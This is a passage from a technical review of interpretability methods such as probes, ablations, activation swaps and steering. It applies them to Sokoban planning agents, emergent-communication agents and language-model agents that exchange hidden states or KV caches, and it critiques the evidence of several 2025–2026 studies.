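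The result for phrases also depends on the task. In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered BERT's score by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4, respectively. Information that one behaviour doesn't need can matter slightly to another, so testing a single behaviour can't show that the network never uses the information. The network may also have used it in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest for phrases.

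Swapping activations, as Ehrlich and colleagues did with their transformer's beliefs, tests sufficiency more directly than removal does. The researcher reruns an episode in which the referent is a cup, but overwrites some units with the values they had in a matching episode with a key. If the agent now says "key", those units were enough to determine the word, given everything else in the network. The network produces each of these values in normal episodes, but it may never produce the combination of cup and key values.

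Steering adds a vector to the hidden state, usually a probe's weights for the desired label. If behaviour changes in the predicted way, and random vectors of the same length do not have that effect, the vector's direction can control the behaviour. This does not show that the network normally relies on it. A failure is also ambiguous, because the probe's direction may not be the one the network uses. Cao's failed attempt to steer an agent by its partner's decoded intent is an example.

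Redundancy and unnatural activations can make any of these tests misleading. If two units carry the same fact and either is enough, silencing one won't change the agent's performance. Unnatural values can lower performance for reasons unrelated to the information, or hide the drop that losing the information would cause. Suppose a unit encodes four objects as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Setting it to zero, which is meant to erase the referent, makes the rest of the network treat every target as the first object, so the agent still gets that object right every time. Setting the unit to its average of 1.5 puts it halfway between the second and third objects.

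### Naming and fetching

Suppose an agent sees one of four equally common objects and has to name it to a partner and then fetch it. Its hidden state can hold the referent in one or two copies. Each copy has four units, one per object, and only the unit for the current object is on.

Network A's hidden state holds two copies of the referent. Copy 1 determines the name, and copy 2 determines which object the agent fetches. Network B has one copy, which determines both. Network C has two copies, and copy 2 again determines which object the agent fetches, but the name depends on both copies because the naming layer computes $2 \times \text{copy 1} + \text{copy 2}$ and names the object with the highest total. A linear probe on the hidden state identifies the referent 100 per cent of the time in all three networks, and in A and C it would do so from either copy alone.

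Suppose that ablation sets a copy to zero and that an agent left without information guesses.

| Network | Ablated | Correct names (%) | Correct fetches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Copy 1 | 25 | 100 |
| A | Copy 2 | 100 | 25 |
| A | Both copies | 25 | 25 |
| B | The only copy | 25 | 25 |
| C | Copy 1 | 100 | 100 |
| C | Copy 2 | 100 | 25 |
| C | Both copies | 25 | 25 |

The selective loss in the first row shows that copy 1 in network A is a dedicated component for naming. Measuring only naming would not distinguish A from B, since both give 25 per cent. Removing the whole layer is equally uninformative because it gives the same result in every network.

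In network C, ablating one copy at a time is misleading, because copy 1 seems to do nothing and copy 2 seems to matter only for fetching. Ablating both also impairs naming, which shows that naming had a backup. If the researcher instead overwrites copy 1 with its values for another object, network C names the other object but fetches the original one, because copy 1 counts double. Copy 1 therefore normally decides the name, which ablation doesn't reveal because the agent can still name the object without it. Network A responds to this swap in the same way, so the swap alone can't distinguish A from C. Ablating copy 1 can, because it impairs naming only in A.

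A selective loss can also arise without any specialized part if one behaviour is more fragile than the other. Suppose a researcher adds noise to the single copy in network B so that it indicates the right object 70 per cent of the time. The agent then names the right object 70 per cent of the time. If it can return a wrong object and try once more, with fresh noise, it fetches the right one $1 - 0.3^2 = 91$ per cent of the time. Naming therefore seems to depend on the copy much more than fetching does, although both use it equally.

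In network A, ablating copy 2 impairs fetching and spares naming. This reverse loss rules out the possibility that naming is just the more fragile behaviour, because then any cut that impaired fetching would also impair naming. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite losses a double dissociation. Even this pair covers only the two behaviours that the researcher measured.

### Steering a plan in Sokoban

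*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear case in which probe directions control behaviour. The agent plays Sokoban alone on an eight-by-eight grid, where it has to push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them. Its recurrent layers keep 32 numbers for each square.

Linear probes predict what will happen on a square from the 32 numbers at the matching position in the agent's hidden state. One probe predicts whether the agent will step onto the square again and from which direction, and another predicts whether it will push a box off the square and which way. Both did far better than probes on the raw picture of the board. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares helped very little, so the information about a square is stored at the matching position, though it may be spread over the 32 numbers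 there.

The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To divert the agent, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. A trial counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. In half the levels the routes were for the agent, and in the rest they were for a box.

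| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors (%) | Agent's route, random vectors (%) | Box's route, probe vectors (%) | Box's route, random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe vectors clearly work, but random vectors scaled to a similar length also diverted the agent about 30 per cent of the time, which shows why the control is necessary. The random vectors' results for the agent's route had a standard deviation of more than 30 points, so some of them must have succeeded often. Disturbing the short route in almost any way may sometimes put the agent off it. The 200 levels of each type are also only 25 designs in eight orientations, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

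Bush and colleagues show examples in which the decoded plan changes along with the agent's behaviour, and conclude that the agent forms a new plan. But they had added the probe's own vector at the edited squares, so the probe's output there would tend to match the new plan even if the agent had not formed one. The agent's moves and the decoded plan at unedited squares are stronger evidence.

The edits may have succeeded partly because they were precise. They affected only the relevant squares, and the researchers renewed them as the agent moved. Their success shows that the decoded plan influences movement. The experiment can't show that the plan serves movement alone, because this agent has no other behaviour that the edits could have left unchanged.

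### An echo that agents learn to check

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, combine probes and interventions in agents that communicate. They study whether agents develop signals about themselves, and they do not claim that the agents are conscious. Each of two agents has a private state with three possible values, which it sees only at the first of ten steps. At every step it sends one of seven symbols, one of which counts as silence, and takes two actions. One action has to fit its own state and the other its partner's. Three linear layers produce the symbol and the two actions from the same 128 recurrent units.

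A linear probe recovers an agent's own state perfectly at every step. Its accuracy on the partner's state starts at chance, 33.4 per cent, and reaches 99.9 per cent after two exchanges of messages. The agent must have learned its partner's state through the channel, which is its only source of that information. When Wu and Xiao closed the channel, the action that depends on the partner's state fell from 91.1 per cent correct to 33.3, while the other action stayed at 97.5. The loss was selective, but closing the channel removed information from the agent and left its network intact.

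Their main experiment returns each agent's last symbol to it as an echo. A quarter of the time, a random symbol replaces the agent's own symbol in the echo. Agents receive a small penalty for speaking, so they often stay silent. The researchers measured whether a wrong echo made an agent more likely to speak at the next step. They compared four groups of agents that had trained with different feedback.

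| Feedback during training | Gain in partner-state accuracy from messages (points) | Change in speaking after a wrong copy of its own symbol (points) | Change after altering its copy of the partner's symbol (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo of its own symbol | 54.2 | 23.1 | −0.1 |
| None | 52.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Its own symbol from another episode | 52.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Both agents' symbols, unlabelled and in random order | 52.2 | 23.5 | 7.0 |

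The third group is an especially good control because its feedback has the same mix of symbols as a real echo but is unrelated to the current conversation. These agents learned to ignore it, so the response requires feedback about the message the agent has just sent. The agents in the fourth group had to work out which symbol was their own, and mostly did.

The extra message also helps the partner. Wu and Xiao let the sender respond to a mismatch as usual, then delivered either that response or a symbol the same sender had used in another episode. This changes what the partner hears while keeping the replacement realistic. In one version, the real response raised the partner's accuracy by 7.9 points, after subtracting the ordinary value of a message at that step. Messages from an unfamiliar speaker made the listener less accurate than silence did in 51 of 90 pairings of agents from different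 training runs.

Their argument that the agent compares the echo with the symbol it intended to send is weaker. They created mismatches either by changing the symbol that went out and echoing the change faithfully, or by sending the right symbol and corrupting only the echo. Both raised speaking by 14.1 points, which they take as evidence of the comparison. But in both cases the agent receives the same kind of input at the next step, a symbol it did not choose, so its response could hardly have differed. The fact that it responds to a mismatch at all is better evidence that it retains something about its intended message.

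Agents trained without the echo do not respond to mismatches but still communicate normally. This is a one-way dissociation, and it comes from removing an input. These agents are also different networks from those trained with an echo, not damaged versions of them. Silencing the echo after training is closer to a lesion. It removed the mismatch response in most pairs, but it still only removes an input that the experimenters supplied.

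Wu and Xiao erased the directions in the hidden state that one probe used to identify the sent symbol, then trained a new decoder on what remained. It scored 43.2 per cent, compared with 62.3 before the removal and 14.3 for chance. Even after they removed about 120 of the 128 dimensions, decoders recovered the symbol 18 to 23 per cent of the time. They conclude that information about the symbol and its corruption is spread widely and tangled together. However, they tested these edits with decoders and did not measure changes in what the agents said or did, so the results show how the information is arranged but not what the agents use it for.

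### Finding the part to remove

In a real network, unlike in the naming-and-fetching example, the researcher doesn't know where the copies are and has to find candidate parts first. A matched control task can help. For example, the agent might see the same objects in two conditions, one where it has to name them and one where it only has to fetch them. Units that are much more active during naming are candidates. Comparing naming with rest would be a poor substitute, because it would also pick out units that respond to seeing an object. Greater activity is still only a correlation, so the researcher has to silence the candidates and compare the drop in performance with the drop from silencing the same number of random units. The researcher should choose the units using one set of episodes and test them on another, because otherwise chance differences in activity will look like specialization.

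A researcher can also learn where to cut. With the trained weights $\theta$ frozen, the researcher trains a mask $q$ with one number between 0 and 1 for each weight, so as to minimise

$$L_{\text{naming}}(\theta \odot q) + \lambda \sum_i q_i$$

The first term measures the error in naming when the mask multiplies the weights, and the second pushes as many mask entries as possible towards zero. The remaining weights are a small set sufficient for naming. A second mask, trained for fetching, is the control. In network A, the two masks would both keep the visual layers and then keep different copies, whereas in network B they would both keep the only copy.

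Masks have trouble with redundancy too. In network C, either copy is enough for naming, and the penalty favours a mask that keeps just one of them. Network C then looks like network A if the mask keeps copy 1, or like network B if it keeps copy 2. The mask shows one way the network can do the task, which may not be the way it normally does it. To find out whether naming depends on the surviving weights, the researcher has to remove them from the full network and score naming and fetching separately.

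Wu and Xiao's agents would suit the full selective-loss test, because each has to report its own state to its partner and also act on it, which correspond to naming and fetching. The probe also already scores 100 per cent. A researcher could silence units or directions among the 128 and check whether the messages still convey the state and whether the agent's own action still fits it. If one component is dedicated to signalling, silencing it should impair the messages but spare the action, and silencing a different component should do the reverse. Wu and Xiao did not run this test. Lowe, Jaques and Wolff and their colleagues intervened on messages, and Nunley cut the evolved agents' sound input. None of these experiments removed an internal part of a communicating agent and then scored its signalling separately from its other behaviour, so they don't show which of the three networks such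 agents resemble.

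## Language models that send each other hidden states

Most of the systems described so far turn a hidden state into a separate message, so a researcher can compare what a classifier recovers from each. In some recent systems built from large language models, one model instead sends another its hidden states, or vectors computed from them, so a classifier trained on the sender's hidden states can also be used to decode its messages.

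### What the models send

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, updates the vectors layer by layer, and uses the last layer's vector to choose the next token. Models that exchange text pass on only the tokens they chose.

In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) have one language model send its hidden states to another. They tested their system, Interlat, mainly on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The sender writes a plan, and the system records the last-layer hidden state for each token. A small trained adapter processes this sequence, which the receiver takes as input in place of a written plan.

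*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes LatentMAS, a method that needs no training. In one version, four copies of the same model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The planner reads the question and then, instead of writing text, uses its own last-layer vector as its next input, after a fixed matrix converts the vector into roughly the form of a token vector. It repeats this for up to 80 steps.

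The planner then passes the critic its key-value (KV) cache, which stores two vectors per layer for every position the planner has processed. A model uses this cache to take earlier text into account, so the critic continues as if it had already processed the planner's prompt and steps. A model working alone uses the same kind of cache, so LatentMAS has no separate store for communication. Only the solver writes an answer.

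Zou and colleagues prove that receiving the cache affects the next agent in the same way as receiving the previous agents' outputs directly. The transfer therefore loses no information, but the proof doesn't show that the next agent benefits from what it receives.

### Structure from before the first message

Agents in a referential game usually start from random weights, so a researcher can compare them with untrained copies. The models in LatentMAS learned their representations from text before they were connected, and they aren't trained further, so those representations can't have adapted to the channel. By the definition used here, this isn't emergent communication. Interlat trains its receiver and adapter, but in its basic version the vectors still come from an existing model that learned from text. For systems like these, a useful baseline is the same model working alone.

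*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* (ICML 2026) analyses four agents that exchange hidden states while solving mathematics, science and coding problems. A linear classifier can tell the tasks apart and identify each agent's role with near-perfect accuracy. Information about whether an answer is correct peaks in the middle layers, but it is equally present in single agents, so the study attributes it to the underlying model rather than to collaboration.

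The high scores for task and role are unsurprising because the problem shows whether the task is mathematics or coding, and each agent's prompt presumably states its role. A probe can recover both from the agent's input, much as probes recovered an object's position from speakers that had no reason to send it.

The result for correctness is more informative, because no prompt indicates whether the answer will be right. The single-agent baseline shows that producing this information doesn't require communication. A model working alone might represent its own confidence, but the baseline doesn't rule out that a second model would benefit from receiving that representation.

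In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the states of agents in LatentMAS itself to identify whether a question was about physics, chemistry or biology. The table gives macro F1 scores for each agent's state immediately after the agent has read its prompt.

| Model | Planner | Critic | Refiner | Probe with blank input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.7 | 76.1 | 68.1 | 21.7 |
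| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 74.1 | 58.1 | 21.7 |

The planner comes first, so it has received no message, and this state precedes its first step without text. The subject is therefore easiest to decode before the agents communicate. Scores were also lower for the later agents than for the planner when the agents exchanged text, so sending vectors doesn't fully explain the decline.

Yang and colleagues also joined each agent's first 20 states into one long vector. For the 8B planner, this lowered the score for narrower subject labels from 47.1 to 22.6. When the agents wrote text, the score rose from 43.7 to 62.1. The probe probably did worse on the planner's hidden states because it had 20 times as many weights to fit with the same questions. Yang and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of detailed information, but the long vector includes the first state, so it can't contain less information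 about the question than that state alone. The comparison with text still suggests that the later states add little that a linear probe can use.

Even a single model's cache can contain much more information than its text. *MEMENTO* (2026) studies a model that summarises blocks of its own reasoning and then discards the blocks. The researchers hid a five-digit passcode in a block and trained a nonlinear probe on the cached vectors of the summary. The probe recovered the digits with 60 to 70 per cent accuracy, although the summary's text was unrelated to the passcode. If a similar probe succeeded on a cache passed between two agents, that alone would not show that the information was there because of communication.

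In *HyLaT*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to send six vectors along with a short text answer. When they plotted vectors from five collections of questions, those from the same collection clustered together. Two directions accounted for 70.5 per cent of the variance. They conclude that the channel organises information by meaning rather than surface form. But collections of questions also tend to differ in format and wording, which could produce the same clusters. Plotting the same model's vectors before it learned to communicate would show whether the clusters depend on that training.

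Mou and colleagues are more cautious about attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier positions. When an agent produces its first vector of the second round, it attends mostly to the vectors its partner sent in the first round. They call this suggestive evidence of an exchange, but note that attention patterns alone are not causal explanations.

### Replacing the message

The audit by Zhang and Emu tests what the receiver uses. They applied it to LatentMAS by changing the message just before it enters the receiver, while keeping the receiver's prompt, weights and decoding procedure the same. There are four settings:

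- The receiver gets no message.
- It gets a message of similar length that the sender produced for another question in the same benchmark.
- It gets a message that it generated itself for the current question, with the same amount of computation.
- It gets the sender's message for the current question.

| Comparison | What the difference in accuracy measures |
|---|---|
| Current message and no message | The overall effect of the channel |
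| Another question's message and no message | The effect of a message without content from this question |
| Current message and another question's message | The value of content from this question |
| Current message and self-generated message | The value of having a separate sender |

The first difference is always the sum of the next two, because the accuracy with another question's message cancels out. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the sum in percentage points is

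$$-1.00 = -6.17 + 5.17$$

Giving the receiver a message from a different question lowered its accuracy by 6.17 points compared with giving it no message. Replacing that message with the right one recovered 5.17 points. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero, so the overall drop of one point is the sum of two larger effects in opposite directions.

Zhang and Emu also tested ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions, and MATH-500, which has competition mathematics.

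| Benchmark and model | Questions | Runs | Overall effect | Another question's message | Content from this question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

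On GSM8K, both components change sign in the larger model. On MATH-500, more than half of the 4B model's gain remains when the message is about the wrong problem. The interval for the value of the right content runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points for the 4B model but includes zero for the 8B model. The intervals for ARC-Challenge also include zero. With only 40 questions and one run, a ten-point gain is a net gain of four correct answers.

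The audit also includes a measure of positive signalling, which here means that a classifier can predict from the message whether the sender's own answer is correct. Zhang and Emu explain how to estimate it but report no values, so their results don't show whether the correctness information that the ICML study found in hidden states can also be decoded from these messages.

They do report how much the message changes the receiver's probabilities for the first token of its answer. In the 8B model, swapping the message changed these probabilities much less than removing it did. Accuracy did not reliably improve when the probabilities changed a lot, and MATH-500 accuracy improved even in runs where they changed little.

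### Help without specific content or a second agent

A message about another question from the same benchmark can still convey that the task is competition mathematics. The ICML study could decode task identity almost perfectly. Swapping messages within a benchmark preserves that information, so the comparison can't show whether the receiver uses it. Zhang and Emu also define a comparison with a message from a different benchmark, which would help test this.

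The message can also change how the receiver reasons. Zhang and Emu limited answers to 2,048 tokens and gave no credit when they could not extract a final answer, so any message that shortened the receiver's reasoning could raise its score on long problems, whatever the message was about.

Du and colleagues found a similar pattern with Interlat. On household tasks like those in training, their 7B receiver succeeded 70.5 per cent of the time with the right message, 61.4 per cent with a message from another task and 62.1 per cent with no message. On unfamiliar tasks, it succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time with the right message and 64.9 per cent with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance. Most of the small benefit on unfamiliar tasks may therefore have come from general properties of the vectors, such as their mean and covariance.

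Training also partly causes the loss from a mismatched message. Interlat's objective rewards the receiver for responding differently to messages from the right and wrong tasks. A receiver trained this way should be sensitive to a swap, even if the content of the right message helps it little.

Useful content need not come from a second agent. In LatentMAS, the receiver sees the same question and runs the same model as the sender, so it can often generate the same content itself. On GSM8K, the 4B model was 5.17 points more accurate with the sender's message than with a message about another question, but 2.00 points less accurate than with a message it generated itself. The interval for the 2.00-point difference includes zero, so there is no clear evidence that a separate sender helped.

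On MATH-500, the 8B model scored 10.00 points higher with the sender's message than with its own (interval 2.50 to 20.00). But the other results imply that its own message helped no more than having no message, while a message about a different problem raised its score by 8.13 points. It is hard to see why a message about a different problem would help more than the model's own message about the problem it was solving. A larger sample would show whether the effect is real.

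### When the receiver needs the information

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a larger audit of LatentMAS and varied whether the receiver needed the sender's information. In one task, only the sender saw a list that paired four invented names with code words. The receiver saw one code word and had to choose the matching name.

With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from an irrelevant list, it answered 117 to 126 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. When given another question's cache, it gave that question's answer about 64 per cent of the time. The receiver therefore used the specific content of the cache, even when it was misleading.

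On ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone, swapping the cache made little difference. Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions in each of five runs. On GSM8K, the 8B model scored 93.68 per cent with either cache, and the 90 per cent interval for the difference was −0.98 to 0.98 points. The 4B model scored 1.52 points higher with the right cache. Zhang and Emu's corresponding estimates, from smaller samples, were −2.29 points for the 8B model and 5.17 for the 4B model. Cheng and colleagues' audit isn't an exact replication, because it used different questions and settings, but it suggests that the earlier estimates exaggerated the effects.

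The larger audit also gives a clear example of a generic effect. On medical exam questions, setting every number in the cache to zero lowered the 8B model's score by 14.7 points, while using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver needed a well-formed cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, another ablation study, found that removing the transfer between agents altogether gave similar or better results on mathematics and science.

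The sender's cache includes its prompt, so a probe would presumably recover a lot about the question, whether or not the receiver could solve the problem alone. But the receiver's use of the cache's specific content ranged from near zero to decisive. That use depends on what the receiver already has, which a probe on the sender doesn't measure.

The receiver's need for information is also not enough to ensure that the information is transferred. Cheng and colleagues tested C2C, which uses a trained network to translate one model's cache for a different model, on the list task. The receiver answered 114 to 117 questions correctly with the right cache and 104 to 126 with another question's cache, so they detected no transfer of the specific content. KVComm, which passes on only some layers, used 11 of 36 in this test and gained about nine points from the right cache, roughly a tenth of what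 LatentMAS gained. The smaller gain is consistent with a code spread over many layers, but KVComm may also have chosen the wrong layers, or the receiver may need the layers to be consistent with one another.

Newer studies have found that receivers use the specific content of messages sent through trained channels. *LatBridge* (2026) describes replacing a message's vectors with those from another problem of the same type. For one group of receivers, this lowered performance from 10.0 to 0.8 per cent in one setting and from 21.8 to 6.5 per cent in another. Because the type of problem stayed the same, task identity alone can't explain these losses.

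Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, gave each of two agents one supporting fact for a science question. The agents were diffusion language models, which repeatedly revise a whole draft instead of writing from left to right. The receiver answered correctly 72.6 per cent of the time without a message, 80.8 per cent with the message for that question and 46.8 per cent with a message for a different question. But the researchers had trained the message encoder with a classifier that recovered the correct answer from its messages, so the messages may convey the sender's own answer instead of its fact.

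### Readable by a probe but not by the receiver

In one case in Yang and colleagues' experiments on LatentMAS, information remained decodable but the receiver handled it badly. They compared the full system with a version that passed on the agents' cached prompts but left out the steps without text. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 81.64 per cent without these steps and 64.20 per cent with them. Most of the loss was in coding, but accuracy also fell from 56.06 to 42.93 per cent on GPQA, the set of science questions they used for the probes.

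The fixed matrix that prepares each vector for use as input caused most of the loss in accuracy. Without it, average accuracy recovered to 81.47 per cent. A probe could identify the subject of a question from the planner's first vector about equally well before and after the matrix was applied, with scores of 89.0 and 90.7. Replacing the converted vectors with random noise of the same length gave an accuracy of 81.43 per cent, so for this model noise was less harmful than vectors from which a probe could decode the subject. But in Qwen3-4B, where the matrix changes the vectors very little, noise was far more harmful than the real vectors.

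The 8B result is possible because a researcher trains a new probe on the converted vectors, whereas the receiver must process them with its existing weights. If a matrix rearranges the information without destroying it, a new linear probe can learn the new arrangement, but the receiver can't unless someone trains it too. A probe trained on ordinary token vectors and applied unchanged to the converted ones would better approximate what this receiver can read.

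Even that probe would not show which part of the message the receiver uses. Zhang and Emu propose starting with the message for a different question, then restoring selected layers or positions from the correct message to see which ones bring back the original answer. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026) uses swaps of internal states to identify the intermediate result that trained language-model agents communicate. Combining such swaps with a probe for the same variable would directly test whether the receiver uses the information the probe decodes.
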